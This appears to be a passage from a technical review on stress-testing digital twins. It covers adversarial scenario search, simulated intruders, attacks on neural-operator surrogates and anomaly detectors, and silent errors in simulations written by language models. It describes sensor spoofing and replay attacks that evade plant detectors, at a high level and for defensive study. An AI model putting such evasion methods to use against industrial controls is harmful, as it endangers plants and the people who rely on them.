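GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5, filters out proposed scenarios that are malformed, repeat earlier ones or break the limits on the inputs. These don't count towards its budget. That is fair if simulations use most of the resources, but it means that the "1" in the table is the number of simulations run, which may be lower than the number of scenarios proposed.

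### Generators that learn from records

Other generators learn from examples of past behaviour. A diffusion model, for instance, is trained to remove noise from corrupted examples, so that it can turn pure noise into a new example over many small steps. A tester can make the new scenario adversarial by adjusting each step towards a lower robustness value, while the learned steps pull the scenario back towards recorded behaviour. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, include diffusion among the main families of methods for simulating road traffic.

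Traffic researchers have large public collections of recorded driving, while a water company may have records of only three seized drains. With so few faults to learn from, a diffusion model that is steered strongly would soon move beyond the range where its training keeps the results realistic. It could, for example, generate a tank that fills while the pump is off.

Rahmani and colleagues also separate models that produce a fixed path from models that respond at every step of the simulation. For example, an attack that follows a fixed path freezes the tank's sensor after three minutes whatever is happening, while a responsive attack waits until the pump has started before freezing it.

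A generator that stays close to recorded data produces realistic but mild scenarios. Das, Kotal and colleagues (2023), in *Change Management using Generative Modeling on Digital Twins*, made a digital copy of a small computer of the kind that controls sensors and trained a generator on 560 records of its running programs. They kept drawing new samples until the overall pattern was within a set distance of the recorded one. The 70 generated records had an average processor use of 0.14 per cent, against 0.20 in the originals. Data like these help an engineer see whether a software update disturbs normal work, but they are unlikely to contain an attack because the acceptance rule rejects anything too unusual.

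### Inventing network failures

*Adversarial Network Imagination* (Sriram, Meng and colleagues, February 2026) describes a design for telecommunications networks that aims to generate new failures with a language model while ruling out impossible ones. It starts with a knowledge graph, a map of which routers, links and services depend on one another and which share resources. The language model is given the relevant part of this map and must propose a chain of events in which each could cause the next. A failure can't, for example, spread to an unconnected router. Sriram and colleagues call this a "causal" language model, but they constrain an existing model through the prompt rather than training one.

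Software turns the proposal into events with a type, a target and a time, such as the fibre between routers B and C failing at 245.8 seconds. A generator may add a traffic surge or a second outage. The twin then simulates the network and records delays, lost data, the time needed to find new routes and the number of affected nodes. Another component tries repairs, such as rerouting traffic, and measures how much they help. The results go back to the language model, which proposes the next chain of events.

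Sriram and colleagues tested the design on two public maps of internet providers' networks, with 120 and 230 nodes, and on a map of connections between networks, with more than 5,000 nodes. They compared it with manually defined faults, a twin that had no language model, and replays of past failures. They report that it produced more varied scenarios, failures that spread further, and larger gains from repairs. Removing the knowledge graph made the scenarios less realistic and reduced how far failures spread.

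These results are weak evidence. The main comparison is qualitative, and the scores for the versions with parts removed are relative to the full system, so a reader can't tell how many more failures the full system found or what resources it needed to find them. None of the three baselines is a search algorithm given the same number of simulations, which would be the obvious comparison. Sriram and colleagues argue that measures of variation don't apply because the twin's simulations are deterministic, but a language model can propose different failures each time it runs. They released no software, so others can't easily check the results. The design may well suit a factory or a power grid, where engineers also have dependency maps, but they haven't shown that it does.

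### Twins that simulate the attacker

*A Security Twin to Defeat Intrusions in Cyber Physical Systems* (Baiardi, Ruggieri and Sammartino, 2025) pairs a model of a network with a model of an intruder. For each action the intruder can take, the model specifies the conditions required, the probability of success, and the access gained. For example, controlling a pump might require a password that only an earlier break-in provides. The program simulates many independent intrusions, using random draws to decide which actions succeed, and counts the routes that reach the intruder's goal.

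In an example with 60 machines and 15 users, the intruder succeeded in 65 per cent of 100 runs, provided that a phishing message had fooled one particular user, and took two hours on average. After patches and stricter firewall rules, the success rate fell to 30 per cent and the average time rose to four hours, but the intruder had also switched to another route. The drop in the success rate is larger than chance would explain, since chance can move such percentages by about nine points either way with 100 runs. The success probabilities used as inputs are a bigger worry. Baiardi and colleagues say that susceptibility to phishing and the choice of strategy are hard to model.

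HunTwin trains its attackers with reinforcement learning. In *Digital Twin for Adaptive Adversary Emulation in IIoT Control Networks*, Parada, Alcaraz and colleagues first attacked virtual copies of individual devices many times to estimate how often each kind is compromised. They put those estimates into a simplified map of an industrial network and trained the attackers on it, in a million matches for each of four network sizes. They then tested the trained attackers in a twin with 100 running virtual devices, where the attackers won 73 per cent of 100 matches against a defender that followed fixed rules.

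The map took little compute to run, which made the training possible, and the result suggests that what the attackers learned on it carried over to the twin. But an algorithm generated the network, so it doesn't represent a particular plant. To win, the attackers had to control enough important devices, but they didn't have to cause physical damage. The defender couldn't learn, and one that could might have done better.

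### Severe or plausible

A search that rewards only low scores drifts towards the most extreme scenario it can reach. Engineers then dismiss the result as impossible and learn nothing from it. But narrowing the search too much may exclude the attack that somebody will actually try.

Some limits are uncontroversial because they come from physics. The tank's pump has a maximum flow, so the level can't jump. A sensor that reads 1.2 metres low would report -0.2 metres when the tank holds a metre of water, so even a simple controller could spot the error. Networks have similar limits. HunTwin's map stops an attacker from appearing on every device at once, and the conditions in a security twin stop an intruder from using a password before stealing it. These limits remove impossible attacks, but a scenario that obeys them may still exploit an error in the simulator.

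Less obvious limits, such as the shape of the inputs, can change the outcome more than the choice of search method does. In the contest's gear test, when the inputs were smooth curves between set points, random sampling found a failure in three of ten attempts, after 932 simulations on average. When the inputs could jump every five seconds, it found one in every attempt, after about 48. In the same test for second gear, smooth inputs were faster, taking 4 simulations compared with 74 for inputs that could jump. A red team should therefore try more than one shape of input before it calls a controller hard to break.

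A common compromise is to add a penalty for implausibility to the score. The tank shows why this can disappoint. Let d be the number of metres by which the attacker lowers the reading. The pump then stops at a true level of 1.7 + d, so the robustness value is 0.3 - d. If the penalty is λ times d, where λ is a weight that the team chooses, the search minimises

$$J = (0.3 - d) + \lambda d = 0.3 - (1 - \lambda)\,d$$

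The highest-scoring attack is the largest shift allowed when the weight λ is below 1, and no shift at all when λ is above 1. The owner needs to know the smallest shift that causes a failure, which is just over 30 centimetres, but no value of λ makes the search settle on it. It is better to require a failure and then minimise the shift.

Adaptive stress testing applies the same idea to likelihood. It looks for the most probable path to failure, usually with a reinforcement-learning adversary that earns more for likely events and a bonus when the run fails:

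$$\max \sum_{t} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho < 0$$

Here p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. Suppose that during one filling, the pump's relay has a 1 in 500 chance of sticking on and the drain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seizing shut. If both happen, the tank overflows within the ten minutes. If only the relay sticks, the level reaches 2.2 metres, which still breaks the 2.0-metre limit. A search for the lowest score selects the double fault, which has a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening if the two faults are independent. Adaptive stress testing selects the stuck relay, which is a thousand times more likely and gives the owner a better reason to fit a second switch.

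Multiplying failure rates can estimate how likely a drain and a relay are to fail together by accident, but not the risk that an attacker will jam both on the same afternoon to cause a flood. For deliberate attacks, the effort required is a better guide to plausibility. Testers can look for the failure that needs the least access, the fewest steps or the smallest change to a reading.

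## False sensor readings and learned physics models

A search for the smallest harmful change to a reading can target a surrogate as well as a controller. Suppose the tank holds 1.5 metres of water and, with the pump on and the drain open, the level will be 1.7 metres in 100 seconds. An attacker makes the sensor read 1.3 metres. From that reading, the tank's equation predicts a level of 1.5 metres after 100 seconds, and the surrogate predicts 0.9. Of the surrogate's 80-centimetre error, 20 centimetres come from the false reading and 60 from a defect in the surrogate. Protecting the sensor would stop this attack but leave the defect, which an accidental sensor fault could trigger later.

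Roy and colleagues' study of reactor cooling describes the most detailed attack so far on surrogates meant for digital twins. It shows that a few false readings can change a prediction drastically, but it is less clear how much of the change is due to flaws in the surrogates.

### Four surrogates for a heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues simulated a heat exchanger, a rectangular channel in which a fluid takes up heat from the wall. Each surrogate receives 102 numbers, which are the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet and the heat flux (the heat entering each square metre of wall per second) at 100 points along the channel. It predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points in the channel, or 15,908 numbers in all. The conventional simulator takes 45 to 90 minutes for each case, and the surrogates take about 2 milliseconds.

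The team ran the simulator 1,546 times, trained the surrogates on 1,236 of the results and kept 310 for testing. It compared four neural operator designs. MIMONet and NOMAD process the whole heat profile at once but differ in how they combine it with the location in the channel. S-DeepONet processes the profile point by point, from one end to the other, keeping a running memory of earlier points. POD-DeepONet builds each output field by mixing 32 fixed patterns extracted from the training simulations. On unaltered test cases, the four had average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 per cent.

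The black-box attacker in this study can replace one, three, five or ten of the 102 numbers before they reach the surrogate. Each replacement must lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data, which allows inlet speeds from 4.25 to 4.77 metres a second, inlet temperatures from 275 to 309 kelvin and heat fluxes from 6,285 to 18,891 watts per square metre. The rule limits the replacement value but not how much it can differ from the original reading, so an attacker may replace an inlet temperature of 320 kelvin with one of 276, a change of 44 kelvin.

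### How few readings an attack needs

The search uses differential evolution. For three altered inputs, each candidate attack is six numbers that specify which inputs to alter and their new values. The search starts with 120 candidates. To make a new one, it takes the best candidate so far and adds a scaled difference between two others. The new candidate replaces an existing one if it moves the prediction further. The search stops after at most 150 rounds, or about 18,000 queries. An attack takes about two minutes on average.

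The team measured success by the relative change in the prediction:

$$E = \frac{\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x)\rVert}{\lVert F(x)\rVert}$$

Here F is the surrogate, x is the original input and δ is the attacker's change. The double bars mean the overall size of a field, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the search changed the prediction by more than 30 per cent. The figures in brackets are for random changes within the same limits.

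| Surrogate | One input | Three inputs | Five inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4 (0.3) | 13.1 (0.3) | 22.6 (0.3) | 36.1 (0.6) |
| NOMAD | 8.6 (0.0) | 22.6 (0.0) | 47.7 (0.6) | 62.3 (1.6) |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1 (0.3) | 94.5 (1.0) | 100 (3.9) | 100 (8.7) |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 (0.6) | 25.2 (1.9) | 28.4 (3.9) | 29.6 (8.7) |

With three altered inputs, the search succeeded in 94.5 per cent of cases against S-DeepONet but only 25.2 per cent against POD-DeepONet, even though the two had almost the same error on clean data. An engineer choosing between them on test accuracy alone would not have known about this difference.

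Success rates depend heavily on the choice of threshold. At 10 per cent, altering three inputs succeeded in every case against every surrogate. At 40 per cent, no attack on a single input succeeded, and altering three inputs succeeded only against S-DeepONet, in 77.7 per cent of cases. A twin's owner therefore needs to know how large an error the plant can tolerate to interpret these rates.

Roy and colleagues take the low figures for random sampling as proof that the search exploits structural weaknesses. But they allowed only 50 random trials per case, while the search could make thousands of queries. POD-DeepONet responds almost entirely to one input, and 50 random choices from 102 inputs will miss that input 61 per cent of the time. Random sampling with the same number of queries would have been a fairer comparison. The baseline does support the more modest conclusion that accidental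 faults in a few sensors would rarely change a prediction this much.

The team also tried projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that uses the surrogate's internal derivatives to choose the small steps that change the prediction most. Against S-DeepONet with three altered inputs, it succeeded in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for differential evolution. Against NOMAD with ten inputs, it succeeded in 82 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for differential evolution. Its settings may have limited its success. It took 100 steps of size 0.01, so if the step size is in standard deviations, one run could move an input by at most one standard deviation, while differential evolution could move it by nearly three. A red team with access to the model's files should run both attacks, since the gradient attack usually took under five seconds.

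The team also replayed successful one-input attacks on the other surrogates. Attacks made for S-DeepONet succeeded against the others 2 to 6 per cent of the time, and Roy and colleagues infer that a mixture of different designs would be hard to fool. However, most attacks made for the other three surrogates failed even when replayed on the surrogate they were made for, where they should have worked again. The repeat rates were 12.5 per cent for MIMONet, 9.1 per cent for NOMAD and 11.8 per cent for POD-DeepONet, compared with 83 per cent for S-DeepONet. NOMAD's attacks worked four times as often on S-DeepONet as on NOMAD.

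One possible explanation is that the team collected attacks that had passed a lower threshold and then retested them at 30 per cent. Another is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which an appendix mentions as active during attacks. If it was active during the search, some attacks would have succeeded by chance and would not succeed again. The percentages for these three surrogates also match counts out of 8, 11 and 17, so the samples seem too small to show that an attack on one design will fail on another.

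### Concentration and magnitude

To explain why the four surrogates differ, Roy and colleagues measured how strongly each input affects the output. They define the sensitivity s of an input as the amount by which the whole output field moves per unit of change in that input, for very small changes. The effective perturbation dimension summarises how these sensitivities are spread over the inputs:

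$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective dimension of a surrogate works like a count of the inputs that matter. It is the square of the sum of the sensitivities, divided by the sum of their squares. For a surrogate with four inputs and sensitivities of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 6²/(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 36/12 = 3. It would be 4 if all four sensitivities were equal, and 1 if only one input had any effect. When it is low, an attacker can get most of the effect of altering every reading by altering only a few.

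The effective dimension doesn't measure how far a false reading moves the prediction. It is 3 for sensitivities of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and also for 30, 10, 10 and 10, but the same false reading would move the prediction ten times as far in the second case. If the sensitivities were 0.003, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the effective dimension would again be 3, yet an attacker could alter every reading and hardly change the prediction. A red team therefore needs to know both how concentrated the sensitivities are and how large they are.

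The measured effective dimensions were 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet, 31.3 for NOMAD and 31.9 for MIMONet. S-DeepONet is most sensitive to the last few points of the heat profile, probably because they are the last to enter its running memory. The search selected the same points without access to the sensitivities.

POD-DeepONet looks like an exception, because its sensitivity is the most concentrated of the four models, yet it resists attacks on three or more inputs far better than S-DeepONet does. Roy and colleagues offer two reasons: its output must be a mixture of 32 smooth patterns, which limits how large its errors can be, and its average sensitivity is low (0.0003, compared with 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0022 for the other two).

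That average is misleading, though, because it covers 102 inputs, and about 101 of POD-DeepONet's have almost no effect. Multiplying 0.0003 by 102 gives a total sensitivity of about 0.03, nearly all of it in a single input. S-DeepONet's total of about 0.08 is spread over roughly four inputs, or 0.02 per input. For NOMAD and MIMONet, a total of about 0.23 is spread over some 32 inputs, or 0.007 per input. This estimate is rough because it treats the sensitive inputs as equally strong, but it fits the results better than the average does. POD-DeepONet is the easiest of the four to attack by altering one input, but altering more adds little because the others have almost no effect. The largest sensitivity is therefore a better measure of vulnerability to a single false reading than the average.

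### Large errors and hidden errors

According to the study's summary, attacks raised the error from about 1.5 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent, and every successful attack on a single input passed a standard check for abnormal outputs. The check flags any output with a z-score above three, meaning that it lies more than three standard deviations from its average on clean test cases.

These results mostly describe different attacks. The figures of 37 to 63 per cent are the largest changes the search produced in each surrogate with any number of altered inputs. No attack on a single input exceeded 40 per cent, so the largest changes for NOMAD (47.7 per cent) and S-DeepONet (62.8 per cent) must have required more than one altered input. With three or more altered inputs, 0 to 28 per cent of successful attacks passed the z-score check, and none of those on S-DeepONet or NOMAD did. The threshold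 for counting an attack as successful varied between 10 and 30 per cent in this test, so the pass rates aren't strictly comparable, but the drop in pass rate is too steep for the varying threshold to explain.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), a follow-up on defences, further separates the figures from the conditions under which they were measured. It combines errors of 37 to 63 per cent with success rates above 98 per cent across all four designs. In the original results, all four designs reached such rates only at the 10 per cent threshold. At the 30 per cent threshold, POD-DeepONet's success rate never exceeded 29.6 per cent.

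The single-input attacks predictably pass a check that looks only for unusual outputs. If an attacker changes the inlet speed from 4.9 metres a second to 4.3, the surrogate predicts the flow for 4.3, which is an ordinary operating condition.

### The missing control run

A more serious problem is that the error E compares the surrogate's prediction for the false reading with its earlier prediction for the true one. In the same example, cutting the inlet speed by 12 per cent, from 4.9 to 4.3 metres a second, should lower the velocities in the channel by roughly as much in any correct model. A perfect simulator given the false speed would therefore also have a large E.

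A control run would separate a defective surrogate from a faithful one. The team would feed the altered inputs to the original simulator, G, and compare the two answers. The change that Roy and colleagues measured can't be larger than the sum of three parts:

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x)\rVert \le \underbrace{\lVert F(x+\delta) - G(x+\delta)\rVert}_{\text{surrogate's error}} + \underbrace{\lVert G(x+\delta) - G(x)\rVert}_{\text{faithful response}} + \underbrace{\lVert G(x) - F(x)\rVert}_{\text{clean error}}$$

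For the tank at the start of this section, the surrogate's total error is 60 centimetres, the faithful response is 20 centimetres and the clean error is zero. For the heat exchanger, the study gives only the total error and the clean error. Rerunning the simulator on 30 successful attacks would provide the faithful response, and would take one or two days at 45 to 90 minutes per run.

Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, uses an attack that searches for the altered input on which the surrogate and the simulator disagree most, rather than the one that most changes the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate were perfect, this disagreement would be zero for every input.

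The two searches can give very different results. Sun compared them on Burgers' equation, which describes a one-dimensional fluid that can form steep fronts, and measured the true gap each time. When the search looked for the largest change in the prediction, the gap stayed at about 0.10, even when Sun raised the limit on the altered input eightfold. When the search targeted the gap itself, it reached 0.13 at the lowest limit and 0.73 at the highest. On the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, a fuller description of fluid flow, searching for change did find real errors. The gap was 191 at the highest limit, compared with 325 for the direct search. (These are raw sizes, so the numbers for the two equations aren't comparable.)

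So the heat-exchanger attacks may overstate the surrogates' faults in some cases and miss worse ones in others. Sun's results don't show which is happening, because they come from textbook equations and mostly from another design, the Fourier neural operator. The attack also needs a simulator that supplies derivatives, which many commercial packages don't.

Another problem with the reported rise from 1.5 per cent is that the clean errors and the attack errors seem to be on different scales. Successful attacks changed the pressure field by 51 to 73 per cent on average. But pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so a 51 per cent change would be about 50,000 pascals, more than ten times that range. Roy and colleagues probably calculated the attack errors on rescaled outputs, where the lowest training value becomes -1 and the highest becomes +1.

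The paper reports its clean errors on unscaled outputs, where a low percentage error for pressure is easy to get. A constant guess of 100,415 pascals would never be more than 2 per cent wrong. On the rescaled outputs, the reported mean squared error of 0.012 to 0.014 implies a typical deviation of 0.11 or 0.12. Since the rescaled values hardly exceed 1, the clean error on that scale should be around 11 per cent or more. The attacks still changed the predictions a lot, but the clean predictions were much less accurate than the unscaled errors suggest.

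The reported errors also cover only pressure and velocity. The study warns that a reactor twin could show safe temperatures while the real temperatures approach the material's limits, but it does not test this.

### Readings that don't fit together

Roy and colleagues argue that their false inputs are physically plausible because each one stays within one standard deviation of its average. They conclude that these inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data, meaning that each is a weighted average of training inputs.

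This doesn't hold for the heat profile. Every profile in the data is a scaled sine curve:

$$q(z) = q_{\max} \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi z}{H}\right)$$

Here z is the distance along the channel, H is the channel's length and q_max is the peak heat flux, between 8,000 and 20,000 watts per square metre. The curve starts near zero, peaks in the middle and returns to near zero. Any weighted average of such curves has the same shape, so a profile with one altered point is outside the convex hull, even if the new value is ordinary by itself.

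The contrast between false and true readings is greatest at the ends of the channel, where S-DeepONet is most sensitive. The smallest value the attacker may insert is 6,285 watts per square metre, but the true reading one point from the end is only about 630, even in the hottest profile. A check that compared each heat reading with its neighbours would detect this tenfold jump.

The study also claims that the false inputs would pass a Mahalanobis check, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the average after allowing for correlations between them. But its estimate treats each altered reading as an independent deviation. The heat readings rise and fall together almost perfectly, so a single one that breaks the pattern would score very high unless the real profiles vary much more in shape than the formula suggests. The published description of the data may be incomplete, since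 sine curves with these peaks would average about 8,900 watts per square metre and the paper reports 12,588.

It doesn't affect attacks on the inlet speed and temperature, which have no fixed relation in the data as described, so any pair of values within the limits is a believable operating condition. When only one input was altered, all the successful attacks on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed either the inlet speed or the temperature, as did 79 per cent of those on S-DeepONet.

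The attacks on the inlet readings are thus hard to detect, but the surrogate's response to them may be largely correct. S-DeepONet's response to false heat readings, by contrast, looks like a defect, although a check on the heat profile's shape should catch the readings that trigger it. POD-DeepONet is practically insensitive to the heat readings, yet its clean error is only 0.24 percentage points higher than that of the best design, so the heat profile must have little effect on pressure and velocity in these simulations. A few false heat readings can change S-DeepONet's predictions by more than 40 per cent, while the simulator's output would probably hardly change.

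### Does accuracy make a surrogate vulnerable?

Roy and colleagues go beyond their experiments and offer a proof that accurate surrogates can't avoid this vulnerability. Suppose that the real system's output moves by s for each unit of change in its most influential input. A surrogate that closely matches the system, in both its values and its slopes, must respond almost as strongly. If the attacker can change that input by ε, then

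$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x)\rVert \ge \varepsilon\,(s - L\eta) - O(\varepsilon^2)$$

Here η is the surrogate's error, L is a constant that links the error in its slopes to η, and the last term is a correction that is negligible when ε is small. As the surrogate improves, η shrinks towards zero, but the attack's effect stays at about ε times s. Roy and colleagues call this an impossibility result and relate it to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers.

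The comparison with image classifiers fails because a different input to a physical system usually should produce a different output, and a surrogate that ignored the difference would be useless. With a classifier, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a cat should not change the label, so any change in the label is an error.

The proof's own assumptions lead to a more reassuring conclusion. They require the surrogate to be accurate to within η throughout a neighbourhood of the original input. If the false input lies in that neighbourhood, then

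$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - G(x+\delta)\rVert \le \eta$$

The surrogate's own error disappears as the surrogate improves. A false reading would still harm any correct model, and no redesign of the surrogate can remove that harm without making the surrogate less faithful.

In practice, the assumption is the weak point. A low average error on 310 test cases doesn't guarantee accuracy near each of them, and it doesn't measure accuracy on heat profiles whose shape never occurs in the data. S-DeepONet appears to fail in such cases.

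A trade-off can still arise in training. Sun trained surrogates on attacked inputs paired with the simulator's correct outputs. For flow through porous material, this made the surrogate more accurate on unfamiliar inputs but somewhat less accurate on the original test set. That loss of accuracy comes from how the training data were chosen and doesn't follow from the proof.

### Fault detectors on a real plant

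Roy and colleagues' z-score check examines only the surrogate's output, but plants can also run detectors on the incoming readings. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 such detectors on two sets of recordings. One set has 53 channels and came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. The other has 143 channels and came from a real test loop used to study heat and flow in liquid sodium.

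Blakely took recordings of normal operation and falsified them in up to nine ways, at four levels of severity. The results below are for the second level, where values are often far from normal but remain within the observed limits, so they don't trigger an ordinary high or low alarm. Blakely fixed the rate of false alarms at 0.1 per cent. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so it raises about three false alarms a day, which a control room could plausibly handle.

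Each figure is the percentage of falsified moments that the best detector of its type flagged. The statistical detectors use long-established methods, such as checking whether readings show their usual correlations, and the neural detectors are learned models.

| Falsification | Statistical, simulator | Statistical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with dropouts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
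| Related readings shifted together | 100 | 100 | 41 | 2 |
| False oscillation in the flow | 100 | 6 | 34 | 1 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the real loop than on the simulator, and even the statistical ones barely detected the false oscillation. The 41 per cent figure is less certain than the others because it varied noticeably between training runs. Blakely can't tell whether the simulation itself caused the difference, since the two processes also differ in equipment and number of channels. Either way, a detection rate measured on a simulator is a poor guide to the rate in a plant.

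None of the detectors caught the replay at this alarm rate. In a replay attack, the intruder records sensor readings during normal operation and later feeds these genuine but outdated readings to the control room in place of live data. For example, while the water in the tank rises to the rim, the intruder could replay an hour of readings in which the level moved between 1 and 2 metres as usual.

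Some attacks escape one detector but not another. One statistical detector looks for changes in how fast readings move. If an attacker adds a constant 20 centimetres to the tank's reported level, the differences between consecutive readings change only at the moment the attack starts. The detector did no better than chance on attacks like this. It also ranked sensors stuck at a fixed value as less suspicious than healthy ones, because a stuck sensor has no noise. A detector that compared the levels themselves separated the stuck sensors from normal data perfectly. A plant that relies on a single detector can therefore miss an entire type of attack, and an average detection rate would not reveal this.

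The percentages are shares of moments flagged, so a low one doesn't mean that an attack would go unnoticed. A detector that flags 10 per cent of moments during an hour-long attack would raise about 12 alerts if it checks every 30 seconds. The data come almost entirely from steady operation, and Blakely expects learned detectors to do comparatively better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes products.

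Blakely's attacks are also not designed to evade the detectors. They are fixed patterns written into old recordings, so the controller never reacted to them, and no attacker adjusted them after seeing an alarm. Differential evolution could make that adjustment automatically by rejecting any candidate that a detector flags. But Roy and colleagues ran their search without such a detector, and Blakely did not test the detectors against such a search, so it is still unknown how far an attacker could push a surrogate's prediction while evading a good detector.

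## Generated simulations that run but are wrong

Checking a surrogate against a simulator only works if the simulator is right. A simulator written by a language model can run without an error message and still describe a different plant from the one intended, even with no attacker involved.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts the errors AI agents make when simulating atoms into benign, loud and silent. Its example is the time step, the interval between calculations of the atoms' motion. If the user asks for 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), a step of 1 is benign because it only makes the run slower. A step of 10 is loud because the simulation crashes at once. A step of 3 is silent because the run finishes with results that look plausible but are physically wrong.

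### From a sketch to a script

Hsu and colleagues' Vision-Language Simulation Model (December 2025) generates factory simulations by writing scripts for FlexSim, a commercial simulator in which engineers normally place and program each machine by hand. An image encoder turns the user's layout sketch into numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the sketch and the text prompt together to write the script.

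Hsu and colleagues trained and tested their model on 120,285 examples from 13 industries, each with a prompt, a sketch and a correct script. They collected layouts and process times from factories, built reference models in FlexSim, and edited prompts that GPT had drafted. Much of the variety comes from timing. Arrivals can follow five kinds of probability distribution, and each machine's processing time can follow nine, so a layout with three machines allows 5 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 combinations of distributions.

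They score each script against the reference with three metrics. The structural validity rate combines connections and objects:

$$SVR = 0.6\,\frac{M}{N} + 0.4\,\frac{K'}{K}$$

N is the number of connections in the reference script, and M is the number of those that the generated script reproduces. K is the number of required objects, such as machines and queues, and K' is the number that the generated script declares correctly. The parameter match rate is the share of parameters whose name, type and value all match the reference. The execution success rate is the share of scripts that FlexSim can load and run briefly without failing or needing manual correction.

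The final model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.999 for structure, 0.992 for parameters and 0.874 for execution. About one script in eight failed to run, although the structure and parameters almost always matched. A smaller version, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored slightly better on execution (0.882) and worse on the other two. The difference in execution is probably due to chance. Every execution rate in the paper is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test on 500 scripts, and chance alone can move such a rate by about three percentage points.

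The test set was a random 5 per cent of the same data, not a set of cases designed to make the model fail. The paper describes no step to stop variants of one layout from appearing in both the training and test data, so some test factories may differ from training factories only in their timing. The scores therefore measure how well the model handles familiar factories and orderly prompts. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether a script meets the user's broader intent, and that users still have to verify the scripts.

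### What the scores miss

Suppose a script declares every object correctly but has only 9 of the 10 connections. Its structural validity is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94. If the missing connection leads from the last machine to the exit, finished parts cannot leave and the line stops, perhaps only after the short test run has ended. The formula also counts only connections that appear in the reference, so as written it does not penalize an extra one, such as a path that lets parts skip inspection.

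A single missing connection can also make a circuit simulation wrong. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) gives the example of two equal resistors that divide 5 volts in half. If one end of the lower resistor is left unconnected, the circuit simulator ngspice returns 5.00 volts instead of 2.50 and reports no error.

A wrong number can be just as harmful. Take a machine at which parts arrive at random, on average every a minutes, and which needs s minutes on average to process one. If both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare, the mean time a part spends waiting and being processed is

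$$W = \frac{1}{1/s - 1/a}$$

With a = 10 and s = 8, W is 40 minutes. If the generator sets the arrival interval a to 15 instead, the script still runs without errors, but W drops to about 17 minutes. A planner who relied on it would promise parts in less than half the time they take. In a script with 100 parameters, this mistake lowers the parameter match rate only to 0.99, and writing 10.1 instead of 10 would lower it by the same amount.

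### How often generated models are wrong

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) counted silent errors directly. They gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, short descriptions of 18 modelling tasks, ranging from a single machine to real production lines. Each model worked as an agent and built the simulations in SimuLean, a simulator the researchers had designed for the purpose. The researchers ran every finished simulation 100 times and compared it with one of their own. A simulation counted as valid only if it matched theirs to within 5 per cent on output and machine use, and 15 per cent on queue contents and waiting times.

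Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid simulation and 6 hit a limit on the amount of text processed. The other 30 produced simulations that ran but gave wrong answers. An automatic check that built each simulation and ran it briefly rejected none of the 216 attempts it covered.

| Silent error | Attempts | Found without a reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | Yes, by a rule that nobody works at a stopped station |
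| Demand doubled although the starting model already included the increase | 9 | No |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | One, by accident |
| Priority rule that the description did not contain | 2 | No |
| Forklift handled parts differently from the description | 1 | No |

People make such mistakes too. When the researchers built two of the tasks by hand for comparison, one of them entered a mean time in a field that called for a rate in both models, and had to correct it. A wrong model can sometimes still support the right decision. In two of the time-unit cases, the simulated output was 60 times too low, but the agent still found the best way to divide the buffer space.

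The problem is more common in physics. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, tested language models on 220 tasks for MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform. Each named block in a MOOSE input file adds a known term to the equations, so a program can rebuild the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones. For the water tank, this comparison would show that the drain term was missing.

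When three language models could use only error messages to repair their simulation files, 74 to 83 per cent of the files ran. About half of those that ran, or 39 to 40 per cent of all files, had the wrong physics. Giving the models reports on the mismatched equations reduced this share of all files to between 28 and 31 per cent. The reports relied on a language model's own interpretation of the request, so they could not reveal whether it had misread the request.

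The definitions of "ran" and "wrong" are loose. A file could count as running if it produced no error within two seconds, so some may have failed later. A file counted as wrong if its weighted score for agreement with the intended equations and conditions was below 0.85. Song and colleagues did not measure how far each wrong file's results were from the correct ones.

Language models can also write the controller logic that a twin needs. In each scan, an industrial controller reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, collected 9,632 results from eight language models on 301 programming tasks. About 84 per cent of the programs compiled, but only 72 per cent matched a reference program's outputs at every scan.

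Some of these errors are brief. One program was supposed to shift four bits by one place, but it copied them in the wrong order and overwrote all four with the new value. Two scans later, a reset cleared the bits, so the final outputs were correct. In a separate analysis of 157 failures, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98.

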